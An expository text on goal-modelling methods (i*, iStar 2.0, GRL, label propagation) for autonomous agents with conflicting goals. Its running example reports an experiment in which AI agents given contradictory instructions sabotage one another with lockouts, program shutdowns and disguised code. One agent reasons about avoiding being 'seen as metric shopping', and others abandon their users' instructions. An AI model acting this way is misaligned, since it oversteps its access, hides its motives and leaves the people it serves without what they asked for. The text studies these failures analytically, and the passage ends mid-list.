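# Modelling the conflicting goals of autonomous agents that share an environment

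## Agents with incompatible goals in one environment

A goal model is a diagram or logical specification of what each participant in a system wants, how it could get it, and what it needs from the others. Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do before it is built, developed these models for organisations in which people have different interests. Researchers on multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that each choose their own actions, developed related methods for software. Both groups use their methods, among other things, to find goals that cannot all be met.

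### Three agents and one backend

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes an experiment with this kind of conflict. Three virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own files and programs) each ran an instance of the same Claude model, one of Anthropic's language models. A fourth machine ran the backend, or server-side part, of an application, written in Python. The researchers told one instance to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. They ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

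The agents' task, as Anthropic describes it, was only to migrate the backend. Every model Anthropic tested ended up in what the company calls a turf war. The agents quickly assumed that someone was impeding their work on purpose. They began protecting their own changes and sabotaging one another by cutting off access and shutting down programs, sometimes with disguised code.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

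- Force: one agent settles the matter by locking the others out of the system.
- Passivity: all agents but one refuse to take any further part.
- Truce: all the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or by some other arrangement.
- Not settled: the four hours run out first.

About 118 of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

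The 98% figure is the share of episodes that ended in a truce, not the share that passed without sabotage. It includes some episodes with the Mythos models in which one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out a task are not necessarily better coordinated, and can resort to force sooner.

The agents' agreements also varied. In many of the episodes that ended well, they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, apologised in the notes attached to their code changes, removed the malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead compared the application's performance in each language and kept the version that performed best. The Rust agent's recorded reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win such a comparison, and includes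 a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents then conceded the codebase and gave up their users' instructions. A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), points out that peace among the agents left two of the three users without what they had asked for. Anthropic's four categories classify how the fighting stopped, so determining whose goal was achieved also requires a record of the goals.

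The experiment shows how such a conflict can unfold but provides almost no evidence of how often one arises. The researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory instructions and, as *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* stresses, the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. The commentary adds that these two conditions rarely coincide in normal use, but it offers no data. Anthropic says that a behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the design, but it does not describe the case. Each episode used three copies of one model, and a mixed group might behave differently. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did badly because they kept failing to consider the goals of others. That may be right, but the experiment does not test it, because the design as described does not vary what the agents know about one another's goals.

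Anthropic did not use a goal model to set up the experiment or analyse it, but the case is good for explaining goal models because it is small and the conflict is easy to see. Each later section uses it, as "the migration example", to illustrate a method that Anthropic did not apply. The example adds one assumption, that each agent works for a different person. Anthropic mentions the agents' "user directives" but does not say whether they came from one user or three.

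### The basic terms

Authors in this field use the same words in different ways. The table gives the senses that apply from here on.

| Term | Meaning | In the migration example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anything that a goal model credits with goals: a person, an organisation, a role or an agent | The Rust agent, and also the person who wants Rust |
| Agent | A system, usually software, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal | Each of the three Claude instances |
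| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | The person who asked for the Rust version |
| Goal | A state of affairs that an actor wants and that either holds or does not | The running backend is a Rust program |
| Quality | A want that an outcome can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree | The backend responds quickly |
| Task | A course of action that an actor can carry out | Translating the Python code into Rust |
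| Resource | A thing or a piece of information that an actor needs for a task | The fourth virtual machine |
| Intention | A goal that an agent has committed itself to pursue, together with its chosen way of pursuing it | The Rust agent has settled on replacing the backend module by module, and has started |

Every agent in a goal model is an actor, but many actors are not agents in this sense. In *Social Modeling for Requirements Engineering*, the introduction to a book on modelling relationships among people and systems, Yu, Giorgini and colleagues use "agent" more loosely, for both humans and technology. For them, the important property of an actor is its autonomy, meaning its freedom to choose its actions. They add that actors in a social world are only semiautonomous, because each considers its relationships with the others when it chooses.

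Yu and colleagues describe actors, including programs, as wanting things because this helps analysts work out requirements. They leave aside whether the actors truly have wants, so one notation can cover people, software and mixtures of the two.

It can be hard to tell a goal from a quality, which older texts call a "softgoal". In an example from Anthropic, someone tells an agent "buy me new shoes". This is a goal, because the person either owns new shoes afterwards or does not. The instruction leaves out size, budget and timing, which any reasonable shopper would also consider. Some of these are qualities, since the shoes can arrive sooner or later and cost more or less. A fixed spending limit is a goal, because a given price is either within it or above it. An agent that pursues only the stated goal may achieve it and still buy shoes the person does not want.

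"Intention" causes the most confusion. The table gives its meaning for BDI agents, which are programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI agent can have a desire for a long time without acting on it, and the desire gives rise to an intention only once the agent commits to it. The related word "intentional" is much broader in i* (pronounced "i star"), a notation for requirements. Yu and colleagues use it to mean that there are reasons and motivations behind behaviour, and the notation counts goals, qualities, tasks and resources as intentional elements. Suppose the Rust agent would also like the backend to use less memory but is doing nothing about it. An i* diagram can include that wish among the agent's intentional elements, but a BDI programmer would call it a desire, not an intention.

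### Four kinds of conflict

A conflict here means a situation in which no outcome satisfies the goals, plans or permissions of all the actors involved. This definition covers several different kinds of problem. The four types below are a working division for sorting the methods, and no standard prescribes them.

- Contradictory goals: one principal wants the only running backend to be a Rust program, and another wants it to be a Go program.
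- Competition for a resource: two agents each need nearly all the memory of the fourth machine to test their versions, and the machine can run only one test at a time.
- Interfering plans: one agent restarts the server to install an update while another is halfway through copying the data.
- Clashing authority: one principal has given an agent permission to replace the backend, and another has told an agent to let nobody change it.

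These kinds of conflict are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Agents that compete for memory can take turns. Agents with interfering plans can often reorder their steps, and then both may achieve everything they wanted. Scheduling doesn't help when goals contradict each other, so at least one agent has to give up or change a goal. When authority clashes, someone must settle which agent has the right to decide, and the agents may be unable to settle this themselves.

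A real case can involve all four at once, as the migration example does, and one can hide another. For example, two agents may keep overwriting each other's files because each wants a different program on the server at the end. This looks like interfering plans, but if a supervisor makes them take turns, the overwriting stops for an hour and then starts again.

It is not always clear whether two goals contradict each other. "Migrate the backend to Rust" could mean that a Rust version should exist. In that case all three agents can succeed, since three versions can exist side by side, and the contest among the Mythos 5 agents relied on being able to compare the languages. The instruction could also mean that the Rust version should run in place of the Python program. Then at most one agent can succeed, as long as there is only one place to run the backend. The contradiction becomes clear only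 when someone writes down the exact state of affairs that each principal wants, along with the facts about the environment that make those states incompatible. Much of the work in goal modelling goes into this, which is why some of the methods use formal logic.

### Where the methods come from

Goal models entered requirements engineering because lists of requirements left out the reasons for them. Yu and colleagues credit Martin Feather with the first outline of a goal-oriented framework, in 1987. The most relevant frameworks that followed are KAOS and i*, both from the 1990s. KAOS, which Axel van Lamsweerde and others developed, starts from the goals of a whole system and breaks them down until each can be assigned to one person or component. Its users can write the goals in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and so can prove that certain goals cannot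 hold together. Eric Yu introduced i* in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. It starts from the actors and represents what each wants and relies on others to provide.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire. A person who intends to take the evening train stops weighing the alternatives, at least for now, works out how to get to the station, and rules out a dinner that would make her miss the train. Bratman thought that people need intentions because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate their actions over time and with other people. Computer scientists used this idea to design programs that must act in a changing world without recomputing everything at each step. A BDI program keeps each intention until it succeeds or becomes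 impossible, and adopts new ones that fit with those it already has.

In KAOS and i*, goals are part of a description that an analyst writes, usually before the system exists. The analyst can look for conflicts in advance by comparing the goals of all the actors, but may have got those goals wrong. A BDI agent stores its goals as data that it uses while running. It has an explicit record of its own intentions, but it cannot check them for conflicts with other agents' intentions unless someone gives it a way to find out what those are.

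### What goals add to a model of behaviour

Most diagrams in software engineering describe behaviour: which steps occur, in what order, and which data pass between them. Yu and colleagues cite as examples UML, a widely used family of such diagrams, and the older data flow diagrams. These notations work mainly by decomposition, which splits an activity into smaller ones. Decomposition does not show that an activity was only one of several ways to reach the same end.

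In the migration example, a log might show the Go agent stopping a program, the program starting again a minute later, and the Go agent stopping it once more. An intruder, a faulty clean-up script or a colleague with a contradictory instruction could have produced that log. The right response differs in each case, and more log entries of the same type may not be enough to identify the cause. The agents in Anthropic's experiment faced this problem. At first they took the others for saboteurs, and many of the truces came after they recognised that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour.

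Modelling goals can also reveal a conflict earlier. In the migration example, the contradiction follows from three instructions and the fact that only one version of the backend can be in service, so it can be found before any agent runs a command. A behavioural model would also need the agents' steps, which nobody knows in advance when the agents choose them as they go.

A goal model also makes it natural to ask "why?" of every entry. Suppose the principal who asked for Rust did so because the Python program was too slow. The principal then really wants speed, and Rust is a means to it. Yu and colleagues call it overspecifying when a requirement treats a means as an end. A fast Go version might satisfy this principal completely, and the conflict with the Go agent's principal would disappear. But if the principal asked for Rust because the staff know only Rust, a fast Go version would be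 no use to them, and a contest decided on performance would measure the wrong thing. The Mythos 5 agents that settled their dispute by performance had, in effect, chosen an answer to "why?" on behalf of their users.

It also matters to whom a model assigns the goals. According to Yu and colleagues, most goal-oriented frameworks treat all goals from the analyst's viewpoint. Seen this way, Rust, Go and TypeScript are three options in one design decision, and the analyst picks the best. In i*, each option can belong to a different actor, who is free to insist on it, and one actor's gain may be another's loss. Yu and colleagues, writing about organisations long before Anthropic's experiment, warn that a new system that seriously harms some of the actors around it is likely to fall into disuse or, worse, be sabotaged.

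All this depends on having the goals right, but Yu and colleagues note that analysts must infer what actors want from indirect information and can never be certain of it. They also list it as an open question whether conflicts and competing interests are easy to represent and analyse. The experiment suggests another limit. The researchers gave every Claude model the same three incompatible tasks, so a goal model built from the instructions alone would be identical for all of them. Yet nearly all the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. The goal model would have predicted the conflict in each case, but not what the agents would do next.

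## How i* represents actors, goals and dependencies

Eric Yu's dissertation, *Modelling Strategic Relationships for Process Reengineering*, introduced i* and used two diagrams to describe a group of actors. The Strategic Dependency model shows who relies on whom, and for what. The Strategic Rationale model shows what each actor wants, how it could get it, and why it might prefer one way to another.

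### Dependencies between actors

A dependency links an actor that needs something (the depender) to an actor that should provide it (the dependee). What the depender needs is called the dependum. In Yu's main example, a patient depends on a physician for treatment, the physician depends on a laboratory for tests, and the physician and the laboratory depend on an insurance company's claims manager for payment. A dependency lets the depender achieve something it could not achieve as easily alone, but also makes it vulnerable because the dependee may fail. If a cashier receives a customer's credit information but would lose nothing without it, Yu treats the information as a mere flow rather than a dependency.

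The type of dependum determines who makes the decisions, as Yu illustrates with a car owner and a repair shop.

| Dependum | Who decides how to provide it | The car owner and the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The dependee | The owner asks the shop to get the car fixed |
| Task | The depender | The owner tells the shop to raise the engine's idle setting |
| Resource | Nobody, because no decision remains open | The only possible remedy is to supply another car |
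| Quality (Yu's "softgoal") | The depender, who picks from the dependee's suggestions | The owner wants an economical repair and chooses between an overhaul and a stopgap |

Yu also grades dependencies by how much a failure would harm the depender. He defines the grades in terms of routines, where a routine is one course of action that an actor has for some purpose. Losing the dependum of an open dependency disables only part of a routine. In a committed dependency, the loss disables the whole routine, and in a critical dependency, it disables every routine that the actor has for that purpose.

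The dissertation includes a rule for when a depender can count on a dependee. Let A(y, φ) mean that actor y is able to achieve φ, in the sense that y has a routine for it. Let C(y, x, φ) mean that y has committed itself to achieving φ for x. Let W(x, φ) mean that φ is workable for x, so that x can plan on it without knowing every detail. Then:

If A(y, φ) and C(y, x, φ), then W(x, φ).

Yu treats this rule as a belief of the depender's that may need justification, not as a law, because real actors break commitments. The rule also applies to only one dependency at a time. In the migration example, each agent can translate the backend and has committed to doing so. Each principal can therefore conclude that her goal is workable, even though at most one of the three versions can replace the Python program.

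Yu describes several ways a depender can reduce its vulnerability. Under enforcement, the depender can make one of the dependee's goals fail, as a patient can by taking his business elsewhere. Assurance is evidence beyond the dependee's word that it will deliver, such as the fact that delivering serves its own interest. Insurance spreads the risk, as when a physician sends samples to two laboratories.

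He uses these ideas to compare ways of organising health insurance. Where the insurer pays after treatment, physicians want quick payment, but claims managers need nothing from physicians and delay helps the insurer's cash flow. Where the insurer must approve treatment in advance, patients may get sicker while they wait and cost more to treat. The insurer therefore also has reason to approve quickly, which gives physicians assurance.

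### Reasons inside each actor

In a Strategic Rationale model, Yu draws a boundary around each actor and puts its goals, tasks, resources and qualities inside. Means-ends links connect a goal to the tasks that could achieve it, and decomposition links connect a task to its parts.

One of his diagrams shows a claims manager whose task is to approve a treatment. This involves getting the treatment assessed and signing the approval. She can have a clerk assess it or assess it herself. If she does it herself, she has to check the patient's policy and get a medical judgement, either from a medical assessor or from records of earlier claims. Asking the assessor takes longer, so the diagram has a negative link from that option to the quality "fast turnaround".

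Yu evaluates such a routine at four levels. An actor has the ability to do something if it has any routine for it. The routine is workable if all its parts are workable, and viable if it does well enough on the qualities that matter. It is believable if the assumptions behind it have enough support. Yu expects people to make most of these judgements, with software helping to organise them.

### Why treat actors as intentional

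In *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm* (around 2001), Yu argues that older methods assume somebody knows all of a system's behaviour in detail and can control it. This no longer holds, because different organisations now build and run the parts of a networked system, and none of them knows or controls the whole. An analyst can still say what each part is for and what it needs from the others.

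His example is software that schedules meetings. The person calling a meeting depends on the software to find a date, and the software depends on the participants to say when they are free. An analyst can use these dependencies to see how the arrangement might fail, without knowing what messages are exchanged. The person calling the meeting still depends on the participants to attend, because the software has no stake in whether they turn up. The principals in the migration example are in a similar position, since they bear the loss if the agents settle their conflict by abandoning the work.

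Yu wants modellers to treat actors as intentional, autonomous and rationally self-interested. The modeller describes each actor by its goals, beliefs and commitments, accepts that nobody can fully predict or control it, and expects it to choose what best serves its goals. Yu also says that actors have social relationships, that their boundaries can change, and that they can reflect on their own situation and try to improve it.

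Yu calls self-interest a convenient idealisation and adds two qualifications. An actor's rationality is limited, and keeping its commitments to others usually serves its interest. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the assumption hard to test, because it then fits opposite outcomes and cannot predict which will occur. An analyst who expects each migration agent to pursue its own goal would predict a contest. When the Go and TypeScript agents concede instead, the analyst can say that social relationships tempered their self-interest.

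### The iStar 2.0 core

Researchers modified i* so freely that newcomers had trouble learning it and toolmakers did not know which features to support. After discussions among i* researchers, Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016) defined a common core in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*.

The guide has a symbol for a general actor and symbols for two specialised types, roles and agents. A role is an abstract description of how an actor behaves in some context, such as "student". An agent is a concrete actor, such as a particular person, organisation or department, so the human principals in the migration example count as agents too. An "is-a" link connects a role to a more general role, and a "participates-in" link can show that an agent plays a role or that one actor is part of another. The core omits Yu's third specialised type, the position, which bundles several roles, and his marks for open and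 critical dependencies.

i* draws goals as ovals, qualities as cloud-like shapes, tasks as hexagons and resources as rectangles. These are its four intentional elements. The term "quality" replaces Yu's "softgoal", partly because some qualities can be measured precisely.

Inside an actor's boundary, four types of link connect the elements. A qualification link attaches a quality to the element it describes. A needed-by link connects a resource to the task that requires it. Refinement breaks a goal or task into smaller ones. In an AND-refinement all the children are necessary, and in an OR-refinement at least one must succeed. A contribution link shows how an element affects a quality, at one of four strengths:

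- Make: sufficient evidence that the quality is satisfied.
- Help: weak evidence that it is satisfied.
- Hurt: weak evidence that it is not satisfied.
- Break: sufficient evidence that it is not satisfied.

Evaluation algorithms use these strengths to calculate how well a choice satisfies the qualities.

Dalpiaz and colleagues merged Yu's means-ends and decomposition links into refinement to make the language easier to adopt, but readers must now work out what a link means from the elements at its ends. For example, a task under an OR-refined goal is one way to achieve that goal, and a goal under an AND-refined task is one the modeller discovered while analysing the task.

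### The migration example as a diagram

Anthropic used no goal model in its experiment, so this diagram is an illustration. It starts with seven actors: three principals, three agents and a "backend host". The host stands for the fourth machine and whatever controls access to it. An i* actor can be hardware or software, and the machine has to be an actor here because only an actor can be a dependee. The three agents are copies of one model, so the modeller can also add a "Migrator" role that all three play.

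Each principal depends on her agent. A complete iStar 2.0 dependency has five parts, and the table lists them for the principal who wants Rust.

| Part | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Depender | The actor that relies on another | The Rust principal |
| Depender's element | Why it relies on the other | Her goal "Running backend is a Rust program" |
| Dependum | What the other should provide | A goal with the same name, between the two actors |
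| Dependee | The actor that should provide it | The Rust agent |
| Dependee's element | How it intends to provide it | The agent's goal "Rust version in service" |

Dalpiaz and colleagues treat the three elements as distinct even when they share a name, because they reflect different viewpoints. The principal may only want a Rust version to exist, while the agent takes the instruction to mean it must replace the running program. The modeller can record both readings and compare them before the agents start.

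The dependum is a goal, so the agent may choose how to achieve it. This may give the agent more freedom than the principal intended, since shutting out the other agents is also a way to get Rust into service. If the principal had asked for a fast backend instead, the dependum would have been a quality. In Yu's dissertation, the dependee then proposes options and the depender chooses among them, whereas in iStar 2.0 the dependee is free to choose. The Mythos 5 agents that compared the three versions and kept the fastest acted as iStar 2.0 allows, but under Yu's definition they would have taken the results to their principals.

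Next, the modeller opens the Rust agent's boundary. An AND-refinement splits "Rust version in service" into "Rust version written" and "Users moved to the Rust version". An OR-refinement gives two ways of moving the users, either replacing the backend module by module or switching everything at once. Switching at once hurts the quality "Service stays available", and gradual replacement helps it. Both tasks need the resource "Control of the running backend", for which the agent depends on the host. The Go and TypeScript agents have corresponding elements.

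To see who suffers if a dependee fails, the modeller follows the links back from the failure. If the host stops giving the Rust agent control, neither way of moving the users works. The agent's goal then fails, and its principal does not get a running Rust backend. In Yu's terms, the agent's dependency on the host is critical, because every routine the agent has needs control of the backend. Hiring a human team instead would not help the principal, because the team would need the same machine.

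The diagram shows the agents' shared reliance on the host as three dependencies that meet at one actor. Dalpiaz and colleagues do not allow dependencies to share a dependum, because one dependency may succeed while another fails, so the diagram has three separate resources called "Control of the running backend". The meeting point shows where a conflict could arise, but it does not prove that there is one, since many physicians can use one laboratory without getting in each other's way. The needed-by link does not record whether a task reads a resource, changes it or uses it up. The core also has no symbol for "one program at a time", so the modeller has to put that fact into a name or a note.

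So far no line connects the three agents, although each can ruin the others' work. The modeller can add a dependency in which the Rust agent relies on the Go agent for the goal "Rust version left in place". The dependee's element stays blank because the Go agent has no goal or task that would achieve it. But a blank can also mean the modeller does not know what the Go agent intends.

The Go agent depends on the Rust agent in the same way, so each can punish the other. Yu treats mutual dependency as a way to enforce commitments, but the agents in Anthropic's experiment used their power over one another for sabotage. They had not promised to leave each other's work alone, so there was no commitment to enforce. Yu's idea of insurance suggests adding a second machine instead. This would help principals who only want their version to exist, but would not settle which version should replace the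 Python program.

### Can the diagram show the clash itself?

The diagram still does not show that the running backend cannot be both a Rust program and a Go program, and a modeller cannot draw this conflict directly in iStar 2.0. Dalpiaz and colleagues allow refinement, needed-by, contribution and qualification links only between elements that the same actor wants. Only dependencies and the two links between whole actors can cross an actor's boundary, and none of these means "conflicts with".

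Putting all the goals inside one actor would not solve the problem. A contribution link must end at a quality, so it cannot show that one goal prevents another. OR-refinement does not help either, because it allows more than one child to succeed.

As a workaround, the modeller can add an owner of the backend who wants three qualities: a satisfied Rust user, a satisfied Go user and a satisfied TypeScript user. The owner's task "Run the Rust version" makes the first quality and breaks the other two, and each of the remaining tasks likewise makes one quality and breaks the others. This shows the conflict clearly, but as one actor's choice. It would mislead readers if no such owner existed or if the agents did not answer to one.

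The restriction follows from the way i* treats autonomy. Yu and colleagues explain that actors cannot directly see one another's goals, so the relationships between them take the form of dependencies. This fits the migration agents, which did not know one another's instructions. But the analyst knows all three agents' instructions, and a conflict link would represent that knowledge. In *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm*, Yu argues that conflicts among autonomous actors are hard to resolve permanently, so analysts need an explicit record of the competing interests and their conflicts. The iStar 2.0 core has no direct way to record the conflicts, though it does record the interests.

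In *Visual syntax does matter*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevičius (2010) ran into a related limit when they tried to draw their own theory of good notation in i*. The theory consists of nine principles that contribute to one overall aim and sometimes help or hinder one another. They treated the principles as goals, but the version of i* they used did not allow goals to have subgoals or receive contributions. They suggested that these rules were too restrictive. In iStar 2.0, goals can have subgoals, and a modeller could redraw the principles as qualities that help and hurt one another. This works because all nine can belong to one actor, unlike the Rust and Go goals.

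The Goal-oriented Requirements Language (GRL) builds on i* and, as Moody and colleagues note, became an international standard in telecommunications. It has similar elements, plus one for beliefs. A GRL contribution shows how one element influences another, and a correlation link shows a side effect. Their definitions do not limit these links to qualities or to a single actor, so a modeller can draw a negative correlation from the Rust goal to the Go goal and another in the opposite direction. This is more direct than iStar 2.0, but the two links show only that each goal harms the other, not that the goals cannot both hold. Readers must work out that the harm is unavoidable while there is only one running backend.

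### An i* model of an AI agent system

In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), Yijun Yu (not Eric Yu, who created i*) applied i* to software built around a language model. His i* model has five actors. A user depends on the agent system to carry out tasks. The agent system depends on a model provider for reasoning and on tool providers for actions such as running commands or searching the web. An operator depends on the agent system for security, monitoring, cost control and compliance.

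He used the model to look for crosscutting concerns, which are requirements such as security that affect many parts of a program. Programmers often write separate checks for them in each part. An "aspect" puts the check in one module and applies it wherever the program needs it.

Yijun Yu looks for candidate aspects by searching the diagram for V shapes. A functional goal and a quality form the two upper points of each V, and the tasks that affect both form the lower one. The "crosscutting density" of a task is the number of qualities it affects. In his diagram, calling the model provider has a density of four, because it can harm security, cost efficiency, reliability and observability (how well people can see what the system is doing). He found 28 of these Vs in a model of ZeroClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents.

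Yijun Yu matched these findings to a catalogue of 12 design patterns. Eight adapt familiar techniques, such as access checks and logging. The other four are specific to AI agents: limits on what tools can reach, detection of inputs designed to manipulate the model, a budget for the text the model processes, and a record of the agent's actions and the reasons for them.

He then examined ZeroClaw's code. It limited the rate of requests in three independent ways and checked file paths in three different ways, so a fix to one check might not reach the others. In a reconstruction of the rate-limiting code, one reusable aspect replaced about 195 lines, and eight functions needed only a one-line annotation each. He reports that two concerns in the goal model, protection against manipulative inputs and the record of actions, were absent from the code. But he also says that the latest version added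 defences against manipulative inputs, so "absent" is too strong for that concern, although the defences may not have had the modular form he was looking for.

The duplicated checks are convincing evidence because anyone can inspect the code. The counts of affected files are less convincing because Yijun Yu used keyword searches, and when he checked samples by hand, only 80% of the matches for security, 64% for rate limiting and 32% for path checks were correct. He also argues that the concerns stay equally scattered as the code grows, but he bases this on four versions, all from a single week in February 2026.

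The study does not show that the i* model was necessary, because it has no comparison with analysts who used a simple checklist. Yijun Yu supports the four new patterns by noting that they address risks in published surveys and in a well-known list of security risks for language-model applications. This makes the patterns more credible, but an analyst could also have found the concerns in those sources without i*.

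Yijun Yu's model shows how i* can represent several people's demands within one actor. Executing an action serves the user's request but harms security and cost efficiency, which the operator cares about. Limiting the tools helps security but reduces what the agent can do for the user. Contribution links can show both trade-offs because all the elements are inside the agent system's boundary. In the migration example, by contrast, the competing demands belong to three separate agents. Yu leaves concerns that involve several agents, such as a shared budget, to future work.

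### Reading the diagrams and using them in practice

Moody and colleagues found no earlier analysis to support what supporters of i* often said, that its diagrams were simple and intuitive. They judged the notation by its "cognitive effectiveness", meaning how quickly, easily and accurately people can process it, and reported "serious flaws". They also criticised the sources on i* for introducing its symbols without explaining why they were chosen. The nine principles they used draw on research into perception and diagrams, but they did not test how well people read i* models.

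One of the principles, semantic transparency, is that a symbol's appearance should suggest its meaning. The ovals and hexagons of i* do this poorly. In later experiments by Caire and colleagues, people who saw symbols one at a time were better at identifying the more transparent ones.

Santos, Gralha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency on Understanding and Reviewing Social Goal Models*, tested whether this advantage carries over to whole diagrams. Their 57 participants, nearly all new to i*, watched a short tutorial and had a key to the symbols beside the model. Of these, 27 saw the standard symbols and 30 saw the most recognisable ones from the earlier experiments. Both groups answered a question about one model and searched another for deliberate errors while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

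Santos and colleagues found no evidence that the new symbols made people faster or more accurate, and participants rated the tasks about equally difficult. But participants spent significantly less visual effort on the model and the key when they used the new symbols. The researchers suggest that the key and the surrounding diagram may make up for symbols that people struggle to recognise in isolation.

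This answers part of the criticism, since a notation with obscure symbols can still be readable when a key is available. But a study of this size could miss a modest benefit, and most participants were computer science students, who may cope with abstract shapes better than other people. The researchers also picked the new symbols one by one, so the set may not have fitted together well. Finally, participants looked for errors that broke the rules of the notation, whereas a reader of the migration diagram would need to notice that two actors' goals are incompatible.

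Dalpiaz and colleagues left the search for better graphics to a later version of iStar. They explained that the actor symbols show a person in a hat. The agent symbol shows the person from the front, with the agent's name on the face, and the role symbol shows the person from above, with the role's name on the hat.

Evidence that industry uses i* is thin and mostly old. In 2010, Moody and colleagues cited a survey of requirements practice in which no participant mentioned i*, and they inferred that almost nobody in industry used it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that most requirements methods neither include nor support social modelling, and they ask for evidence that it works on large models and gives analysts new and valuable insights. In his dissertation, Yu mentions a trial of the Strategic Dependency model in a large software maintenance organisation, but he says it still needed testing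 on realistically large domains. In 2016, Dalpiaz and colleagues still described the use of i* as largely academic and said the most critical difficulty was spreading it beyond experts.

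## Calculating which goals a choice satisfies or defeats

An analyst can also use a goal model to compare choices before anyone acts on them. The usual technique is label propagation. The analyst marks some elements of the model, usually tasks, as done or not done. A procedure then carries these values along the links to the goals and qualities that the tasks affect, and then to higher goals, until every element it can reach has a result. In this literature, the opposite of a "satisfied" goal is a "denied" one, which means there is evidence that the goal will fail.

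The difficult case for any such procedure is an element that one task helps and another harms. The three methods below differ mainly in how they handle this mixed evidence. One asks a person, another keeps the evidence for and against separate, and GRL's algorithm adds it all into a single score.

A small part of the migration example is enough to compare them. Suppose the Rust agent carries out two tasks. "Deploy new backend" helps the quality "service stays available" because the old Python program sometimes crashes. "Block rival deployments" hurts it because shutting down programs and cutting off access also interrupt users. The links and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic's experiment.

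### Asking a person to settle mixed evidence

Horkoff and Yu (2014) point out in *Interactive goal model analysis for early requirements engineering* that goals are abstract and hard to measure when a project starts, which makes automated procedures difficult to apply. Their procedure therefore relies on human judgement. They describe it in a workshop paper in *iStar 2011*, edited by Castro, Franch and colleagues (2011). The procedure uses six labels, ranked from most to least desirable: satisfied, partially satisfied, unknown, conflict, partially denied and denied.

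The analyst gives some elements a starting label, and software passes the labels along the links by fixed rules. When an element receives partial or conflicting labels that the rules cannot resolve, the software prompts the analyst for a decision, uses it in place of the rules for that element, and continues.

In Horkoff and Yu's example, an application can restrict the structure of passwords and can ask users a secret question. Both options affect usability, which affects whether the application attracts users. If the application does both, the analyst may decide that usability has a conflict. From then on, the model contains the rule "if both options are satisfied, usability has a conflict".

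In the migration example, the goal "service stays available" receives "partially satisfied" from the deployment and "partially denied" from the blocking. An analyst who knows that a lockout usually lasts for hours might choose "partially denied", while another might choose "conflict". The procedure lets analysts use knowledge that isn't in the diagram, but two people can get different results from the same diagram.

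The same person can also be inconsistent. Horkoff and Yu saw students make judgements that contradicted their own models and carry on without changing either. They proposed that the software should warn the analyst about four kinds of judgement:

- "Unknown", when none of the incoming labels is unknown.
- A negative label, when none of the incoming labels is negative.
- A positive label, when none of the incoming labels is positive.
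- "Conflict", when the incoming labels are all positive or all negative.

A further check compares each judgement with earlier ones. Identical evidence should lead to the same label, and better evidence should not lead to a worse one. Suppose security is partially satisfied, usability is partially denied, and the analyst judges that "attract users" has a conflict. If usability later improves to "conflict", the label for "attract users" should not get worse. Horkoff and Yu say this rules out "unknown" as well as the two negative labels, although their own ranking puts "unknown" above "conflict", and it is not obvious which of the two is worse. When they published the checks, they had not yet tested whether the warnings led people to improve their models.

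### Keeping the evidence for and against apart

*Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002) gives every goal two values: Sat, the evidence that the goal is satisfied, and Den, the evidence that it is denied. Each can be full, partial or none. Because the two values are separate, strong evidence that a goal is denied does not erase the evidence that it is satisfied.

Their links include "+" and "−" for partial influence and "++" and "−−" for full influence. In the table, each link starts at the source element and ends at the target element.

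| Link | Sat of the target | Den of the target |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The lowest Sat among the sources | The highest Den among the sources |
| OR | The highest Sat among the sources | The lowest Den among the sources |
| + | The source's Sat, but at most partial | The source's Den, but at most partial |
| − | The source's Den, but at most partial | The source's Sat, but at most partial |
| ++ | The source's Sat | The source's Den |
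| −− | The source's Den | The source's Sat |

In each round, the algorithm applies these rules to every goal and keeps the highest Sat and the highest Den that the goal has received so far. It stops when a round changes nothing, which must eventually happen because the values never go down and cannot rise above "full". Giorgini and colleagues prove that a model with n goals needs at most 6n + 1 rounds, and that the algorithm finds exactly the conclusions that follow from the rules. Their main example, a model of an American carmaker, has 32 goals and events, so the limit is 193 rounds. In their tests, the algorithm never took more than five rounds.

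A goal has a strong conflict when there is full evidence both for and against it, and a weak conflict when there is evidence both for and against it but at least one side is only partial. In the migration example, "service stays available" has a weak conflict because the evidence on both sides is partial. The software reports this automatically.

The method can also represent the clash between the agents' goals, which the iStar 2.0 core cannot. The analyst adds a "−−" link from "running backend is a Rust program" to "running backend is a Go program", and another in the opposite direction. If she then marks both goals as satisfied, the links produce full evidence against each goal, and the software reports two strong conflicts.

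These two links should pass on satisfaction only. If Rust is in service, Go is not, but Rust's failure does not put Go in service, because TypeScript might win. Giorgini and colleagues added one-way links for such cases. In their model, higher sales at General Motors reduce Toyota's sales, but lower sales at General Motors do not imply that Toyota sold more.

The analyst had to know that the two goals were incompatible before she could draw the links. Without those links, the algorithm detects no conflict between the goals.

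Weak conflicts are common and not very informative, so Giorgini and colleagues also made a numerical version, which treats Sat and Den as probabilities between 0 and 1. For two sources with probabilities p and q, the rules for satisfaction are:

- AND: p × q
- OR: p + q − (p × q)
- A "+" link with weight w: p × w

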